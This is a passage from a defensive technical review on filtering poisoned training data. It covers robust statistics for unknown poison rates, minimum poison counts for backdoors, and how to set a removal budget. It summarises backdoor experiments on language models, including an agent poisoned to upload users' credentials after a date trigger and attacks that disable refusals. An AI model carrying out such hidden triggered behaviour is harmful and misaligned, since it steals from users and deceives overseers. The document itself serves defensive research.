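The tails of the clean distribution therefore matter a great deal. The Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|), has heavier tails than the normal. For a shift of up to about 0.05, the corresponding formula for the poison is never negative, so the match is exact and even an infinite clean sample can't rule out the shift. Distributions with lighter tails than the normal give shorter intervals. Heavy tails are a problem for filters because Hayase and colleagues found them in some directions of clean representations.

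Luo and Gao also show that the interval stops shrinking when σ is unknown, even if the defender knows it to within a factor of two. The attacker can then disguise a shift by making the clean data seem slightly more spread out than they are. The interval also stops shrinking if the attacker can remove clean examples as well as add poison. In both cases, the best interval length has the same order as before if the rate is known.

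### The cost for a class of ordinary size

These results describe how interval lengths change as the data grow, but the constants also matter a great deal for a class of 5,000 images. The next table applies the explicit formulas in Luo and Gao's paper to clean normal data at 95% confidence. The first two rows use an interval centred on the median.

| What the defender does | Length with 5,000 values | Length with 1,000,000 values |
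|---|---|---|
| Knows that the rate is 0 | 0.10σ | 0.007σ |
| Treats the rate as 5% | 0.36σ | 0.26σ |
| Uses the interval that adapts to any rate up to 5% | About 1.3σ | About 0.9σ |

At both sizes, the adaptive interval is several times longer than the one from assuming the worst case of 5%, and its advantage appears only with far more data than any real dataset contains. With 5,000 values and 5% poison, the simple version of the disguise can hide a shift of only about 0.012σ, which is less than the ordinary sampling error of 0.014σ. The theorem shows that not knowing the rate must eventually make the interval much longer, but not that this happens for one class with a firm upper limit of 5%.

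When the maximum possible rate is smaller, not knowing the exact rate lengthens the interval even less. Luo and Gao show that if the defender knows the rate is at most 1/√n, the best interval has the same order of length as with a known rate. For n = 5,000 images, that maximum is 1.4%, or about 71 poisons.

### More dimensions and weaker attackers

Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend the result to data with d dimensions, where the interval becomes a region around the mean. If the rate is known, the best diameter is of the order of √(d/n) + ε. If it is unknown, the order is

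1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε)

The effective sample size is now the number of examples per dimension. SPECTRE's representations had 4,096 entries, so a class of 5,000 images has only about 1.2 examples per dimension, which is far too few for this theory to guarantee a small region.

The best region is also impractical to compute, because the construction combines intervals from every possible direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that no algorithm avoids this problem. To reach a diameter of about 1/√m, methods in a broad family that use statistical averages of the data need either exponentially many averages or a number of samples that grows like d raised to a multiple of m. The algorithm Diakonikolas and colleagues propose roughly achieves this limit. With d = 100 dimensions and m = 4, d^m is 100 million.

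The problem is easier when the attacker is weaker. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) assumes that every example, clean or contaminated, has measurement noise from the same normal distribution. The attacker can choose the value that the noise is added to, but not the noise itself. This would describe a laboratory whose instruments work properly but whose samples include some of the wrong material.

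Their method tests each candidate for the clean mean:

1. Mathematically remove the known noise from the data.
2. Subtract half of the total probability at the candidate value.
3. Check whether the remainder could still be a probability distribution.

Clean data make up more than half of the total, so subtracting half of the total at the true mean leaves a valid remainder. Any other value has less than half of the total to subtract, so the remainder is negative. The method keeps every candidate mean whose remainder is not negative, with some allowance for sampling error.

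If the data are clean, the best interval length is of order σn^(−1/2) when the rate is known and σn^(−1/4) when it is not. For 5,000 values, these are 0.014σ and 0.12σ, ignoring constants. If the defender doesn't know σ either, the order is at best σn^(−1/8), or 0.34σ. Not knowing the rate still makes the intervals much longer, but they shrink much faster as n grows than they do under Huber's model.

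| Clean data | Best length, rate known | Best length, rate unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ known | σ(1/√n + ε) | σ(1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε)) |
| Normal, σ unknown | σ(1/√n + ε) | σ |
| Normal, d dimensions, σ = 1 | √(d/n) + ε | 1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε) |
| Two groups with the same noise, σ known | σ(1/√n + ε/√L) | σ(1/n^(1/4) + √ε/√L) |

In the last row, L is the larger of 1 and log(enε²), where e is the base of natural logarithms.

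A defender has to choose between the models before looking at the data. Wang and colleagues prove that an interval valid for every attack in Huber's model can't also achieve the shorter length when the attacker is weak. Huber's model is the safer choice for backdoor attacks because the attacker designs the poisoned images, so their representations may not have the same spread as those of clean images, even though both pass through the same network.

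In at least one setting, a confidence interval built without knowing the rate is longer than the best interval for a known rate by at most a constant factor. Xie, Gao and Lafferty (2025), in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, study regression, where the aim is to learn how an outcome depends on some inputs. The attacker can corrupt the random error in the outcomes but can't change the inputs or match the corruption to them. With n examples and a corruption rate of ε, their interval has a length of the order of 1/√(n(1−ε)²), which is the best possible even when ε is known, although the data still don't determine ε. This result relies on the corruption being unrelated to the inputs, and a backdoor attack violates that condition because the attacker pairs a trigger in the input with a chosen label.

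### Certifying a class as clean

These intervals are for the clean mean, but a defender who wants to certify a class needs an upper limit on the poison rate itself. The data can't provide a useful one. Suppose a procedure gives an upper limit that is correct at least 95% of the time for every kind of poison and every rate up to 30%. One attack uses poison with the same distribution as the clean data, at a rate of 30%. The procedure must then give a limit of at least 30% in 95% of cases. But a class poisoned in this way has the same distribution as a clean class, so the procedure must also give a limit of at least 30% for 95% of clean classes.

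More images don't help determine the poison rate, and even perfect knowledge of the clean distribution can give only a lower limit on it, as the comparison with clean reference examples does. A defender can therefore sometimes prove that a class is poisoned, but has no similar way to prove that it is clean.

Poison does no harm if its images and labels have the same distribution as clean data, since training on it is the same as training on more clean data. But a filter compares representations, and images with a working trigger can have representations that look clean. Hayase and colleagues suspected this had happened when SPECTRE removed none of the deer images that an attacker had labelled as cars.

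A negative test can still rule out particular kinds of poison. In the model with one normal score per image, about 17 of 25 poisons with a shift of 4σ would score above 3.5σ, compared with about one image in a clean class of 5,000. If the defender finds only one or two images above 3.5σ, that attack is very unlikely. The same result is almost no evidence against 25 poisons with a shift of 1σ, or against poison that stands out in a direction the score doesn't measure.

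To be confident that the rate is below 1%, the defender needs information from outside the images. Collection records might show, for example, that untrusted contributors supplied no more than 50 of the 5,000 images in the class. That 1% limit holds whatever the poison looks like. It is also below 1.4%, the point at which not knowing the exact rate stops affecting the order of the interval for the clean mean.

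## Choosing how much to remove and checking the result

A defender can use evidence from outside the images to limit the removal budget. Records of where the data came from can give an upper limit on the number of poisons. Experiments on attacks suggest how many poisons are too few to matter.

### Limits from the data's sources

If the defender trusts some sources more than others, they can set a separate upper limit on the poison rate for each source. Suppose a class has 10,000 images: 7,000 that the defender's staff photographed, 2,500 from a contractor whose work is at most 4% poison, and 500 that strangers uploaded. If the staff's images are all clean and any of the uploads could be poisoned, the class contains at most 0 + 100 + 500 = 600 poisons, or 6%. Deleting all the uploads would lower the limit to 100 poisons among 9,500 images, or about 1%.

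The contractor's 4% could come from an audit. If someone checks 75 of the contractor's images at random and finds no poison, the poisoned share is below 4% with 95% confidence. This bound covers only poison the checker can recognise. *SAGE* notes that label-consistent poison survives inspections that would expose a changed label.

Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, study data in which each example has its own probability of corruption. The defender needs only an upper limit on each probability, accurate to within a constant factor. For the mean of bounded data, the best possible method simply ignores every example whose rate is above some threshold t, chosen to minimise

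1/N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of examples with a rate of t or less. In the example above, the staff photographs alone give 0.00014, and adding the contractor's images raises this to 0.0017. Ignoring constant factors, the contractor's images would improve the estimate only if their rate were below about 0.6%. A classifier may still need them for variety, so the threshold doesn't transfer directly to training.

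For web data, the limits come from studies of how much an attacker could change. *SAGE* cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its about 400 million captioned images, by buying expired web domains. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a dataset for training language models. Each figure covers one way to poison the data, and an attacker could use several.

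No such limit applies if the attacker assembles the data. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* that researchers usually assume a poison rate of 5% or less because the attacker has to hide from the model's builder. A malicious builder could poison the whole dataset.

### How many poisons an attack needs

Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on web text, adding poisoned documents to teach the models to produce gibberish when they see a trigger. Larger models trained on more text, so a fixed number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of it. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach this behavior, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

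The pattern was similar when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The number needed grows roughly with log log n, where n is the size of the dataset. Their fitted formula implies that going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples raises the number needed by only about a sixth. The learning rate mattered much more. With 1,000 training examples, raising it sixteenfold cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

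If the number of poisons stays fixed while the dataset grows, the poison rate shrinks towards zero. The next table shows this for 250 poisons in one class. The last column applies the condition under which Tran and colleagues prove that the spectral-signature filter separates poisoned data from clean data.

| Clean examples in the class | Poison rate | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|---|
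| 5,000 | 4.8% | 11σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 155σ |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.000025% | 4,900σ |

In most experiments, the number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rise together. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied them separately in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned a language model that runs commands on a user's computer, and the poisoned examples taught it to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 runs, they used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. It was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, but often was with 1,000 or more. The poisoned share had no steady relationship with success.

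Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was less well hidden, because most of the backdoored models uploaded credentials even without the trigger.

Other attacks need far fewer poisons. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) poisoned small add-ons that adapt a language model to a new task, in this case recognising malicious prompts. With 546 clean examples and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average attack success rate was 31% with 15 poisons, 73% with 20 and 94% with 24. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 58% with only five poisons. With 25 poisons, the standard add-on reached 100%, while one with half the rank, and so less capacity, reached only 53%.

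There is therefore no single safe number. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model was the most vulnerable to an attack that stops it refusing harmful requests, but the same model resisted an attack on its classifications that nearly always worked on models with 1 or 4 billion parameters. A defender can use a minimum count only for attacks and training methods similar to those in the experiment that produced it.

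### When the clean data matter

Adding clean data can even make a fixed number of poisons more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a language model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, each for a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 similar lists written for other users without the German instruction, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Training on the poison alone for just as long did not have this effect.

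Their explanation is that every poisoned example contains both the task and the trigger, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task. In a simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned ones. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists a change in the response to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisons give a strength of 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. With 500 poisons, the strength can't exceed 25%, however much clean data there is.

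A defender who tests a suspicious source by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly judge it safe. By contrast, *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data weakened its attack, although this requires a large amount of trusted data.

The share of poisoned data matters more when the attacker wants to make the model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) replaced part of a language model's training text with poison and measured how much worse the model did on clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the poison rate, so a fixed number of poisons would do less harm as the dataset grew. A minimum count is therefore a useful guide for backdoors but not for all kinds of poisoning.

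### The lethal dose conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a limit on how much poison any defence could withstand. Suppose the most data-efficient learning method needs n clean examples to reliably predict a particular input's label. According to the conjecture, a defence with N training examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisons before an attacker can reduce its accuracy on that input to the level of a random guess. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can remove examples as well as add them.

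The intuition is that if N/n of the dataset's N examples are poisoned, a random draw of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. The defender can then no longer count on getting enough clean data to learn the task. The paper proves the conjecture in several simple settings. In one, the learner can already sort examples into k groups and only has to learn each group's name. Learning the names takes about k clean examples, and poisoning about 1/k of the dataset defeats any defence.

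The conjecture is compatible with the experiments on fixed counts, even though N/n grows with the dataset, because those experiments measured how much poison defeats ordinary training, while the conjecture concerns the best possible defence. If n is 500, the limit is on the order of 100 poisons for a dataset of 50,000 and two million for a dataset of a billion. A good enough defence might therefore withstand a few hundred poisons in a very large dataset.

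One candidate is Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains many models on different parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Each poisoned example can affect only the models trained on it, so the defender doesn't need to find the poison or know its rate. If the conjecture is true, this method comes within a constant factor of the limit when it uses the most data-efficient learner. But the conjecture doesn't specify the constants, so a defender can't use it to decide how many examples to delete.

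### A rule for the budget

A defender who is unsure how many poisons there are has to weigh two mistakes. Let c_u be the harm from leaving one poison in the data and c_o the harm from removing one clean example. Let F(b) be the defender's estimate of the probability that the class contains at most b poisons.

Suppose the ranking is perfect and the defender has already deleted b examples. The next one is a poison with probability 1 − F(b) and clean with probability F(b), so deleting it is worthwhile as long as

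c_u(1 − F(b)) > c_o F(b)

The defender should stop removing examples when F(b) reaches c_u/(c_u + c_o). Shops use the same rule to decide how much stock to order when demand is uncertain. If a surviving poison does 20 times as much harm as losing a clean example, the stopping point is 20/21, or about the 95th percentile of the believed number of poisons. This already includes a safety margin, so the defender shouldn't also multiply the result by 1.5.

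The defender can choose the cost ratio by deciding how much clean data they would give up to stop an attack. A defender who would give up 2,500 clean images to remove 125 poisoned ones has a ratio of 20. Under the rule, a defender with this ratio deletes nothing from a class that has at least a 95.2% chance of containing no poison.

With an imperfect ranking, the next example may be clean even when much poison remains. The defender should delete it only if its probability of being poison exceeds c_o/(c_u + c_o), which is 4.8% when c_u/c_o is 20. The table applies this rule to 125 poisons among 5,000 clean images. It assumes that clean scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and that poison scores follow the same distribution, shifted upwards.

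| Shift of the poisons | Images to delete | Poisons caught | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4σ | 195 | 121 | 74 |
| 3σ | 321 | 112 | 209 |
| 2σ | 538 | 93 | 445 |
| 1σ | 635 | 53 | 582 |
| 0.5σ | 270 | 16 | 254 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the ranking gets worse, the best budget first rises because more clean images are mixed in with the poison. It then falls because further deletions remove too little poison. With no shift, every image has a 2.4% chance of being poison, which is below the cutoff.

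A minimum effective count lowers the budget. If up to m surviving poisons do no harm, then with a perfect ranking the defender should continue only while

c_u P(M > b + m) > c_o P(M ≤ b)

where M is the number of poisons and P stands for probability. This usually lowers the budget by a little less than m. If the harm instead jumps from nothing to a working backdoor at a certain number of survivors, and a backdoor would be very costly, the best budget is close to the upper limit on the number of poisons minus m. Both versions depend on knowing m, and an estimate that is too high leaves a working attack in the data.

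### A worked case

Suppose an attacker adds 125 truck images, each marked with a one-pixel trigger, to the deer class of CIFAR-10. The defender doesn't know this, but has records showing that outside contributors supplied 250 of the images in each class. The records don't identify those images, so the defender can't search only them or delete them all.

Suppose a defender gives each class a 10% chance of being poisoned, then runs a test that catches 80% of poisoned classes and flags 5% of clean ones. If the test flags only the deer class, the chance that the deer class is poisoned rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. The chance for each of the other classes falls to 2.3%, low enough that the defender deletes nothing from them.

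Based on the records, the class contains at most 250 poisons. The defender sets the lower end of the range at 31 because Hayase and colleagues found that the one-pixel attack succeeded only 7.5% of the time with that many. The range is 0.6% to 4.9% of the class. The defender assumes that, if the class is poisoned, every number of poisons in the range is equally likely.

**Budget.** With a cost ratio of 20, the defender needs the number of poisons at which F reaches 95.2%. There is a 36% chance that the class is clean, so this point lies 92.6% of the way through the range:

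31 + 0.926 × 219 ≈ 234

If the defender considered 15 surviving poisons harmless, the budget would fall to 219.

**Removal and retraining.** The defender deletes the 234 highest-scoring images from the deer class. In Hayase and colleagues' main test with this attack, SPECTRE caught 122 of the 125 poisons. If the ranking is equally good here, the defender also deletes 112 real deer images and leaves three poisons. When Hayase and colleagues retrained with three poisons left, the attack success rate was 0.0%. A defender who knows only a range for the number of poisons might get a worse ranking than SPECTRE did with the correct number.

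The next table compares this plan with others, assuming the filter catches 122 poisons whenever it runs on the deer class. In the last column, each surviving poison counts as 20 lost clean images.

| Plan | Poisons left | Clean images lost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 125 | 0 | 2,500 |
| 234 from the deer class | 3 | 112 | 172 |
| 234 from every class | 3 | 2,218 | 2,278 |
| 375 from every class (1.5 times the upper limit) | 3 | 3,628 | 3,688 |
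| 234 from the wrong class | 125 | 234 | 2,734 |

Filtering every class loses about 20 times as much clean data as filtering only the deer class. At this cost ratio, filtering every class is hardly better than using no filter, and it is worse with the larger budget. A defender who would still rather filter every class than risk a backdoor should use a higher cost ratio.

The saving depends on the class test, which had a 20% chance of missing the deer class and leaving all 125 poisons in place. It also had a 37% chance of flagging at least one of the nine clean classes, and each false alarm would have removed 234 more clean images.

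### Checks after retraining

The defender can repeat the class test on the retrained network. If the deer class still stands out, the filter probably left a lot of poison behind or removed the wrong images. A normal result is weaker evidence that the filter worked. With SCAn, for example, 30 remaining poisoned images would produce only about a quarter of the original signal at the same distance. The deer class has also lost its most unusual images, so it could look more uniform than a clean class even if some poison remains.

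The defender can also check the result by running the filter with several assumed rates, such as 0.6%, 2.4% and 4.9% in the worked case, and comparing the images it removes. If the highest-ranked images change a lot, the ranking depends heavily on the assumed rate and deserves little trust. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, as the spectral-signature filter's failure on the one-pixel attack shows.

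Looking at the images on either side of the cutoff can show whether the budget was too small. Trucks labelled "deer" just below it would be a clear reason to delete more. If the defender checks 62 randomly chosen images from the stretch below the cutoff and finds no poison, the poisoned share of that stretch is below 4.8% with 95% confidence, so further deletion isn't worthwhile at a cost ratio of 20. Inspection fails when a person can't recognise the poison, as with the number lists in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, which contained no German at all. It can also miss poison that a bad ranking has placed far below the cutoff.

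Accuracy on clean test images should be measured separately for each subgroup, since the average can hide the loss of a rare one. This requires subgroup labels and enough test images in each subgroup. If a subgroup makes up 5% of 1,000 test images of deer, its accuracy is measured on only 50 images. With a true accuracy of 90%, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about four percentage points by chance.

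Clean accuracy can show that the filter removed too much, but it is almost no help in detecting surviving poison. In Lelle's experiments, clean accuracy stayed between about 94% and 97% while the attack success rate ranged from zero to 100%.
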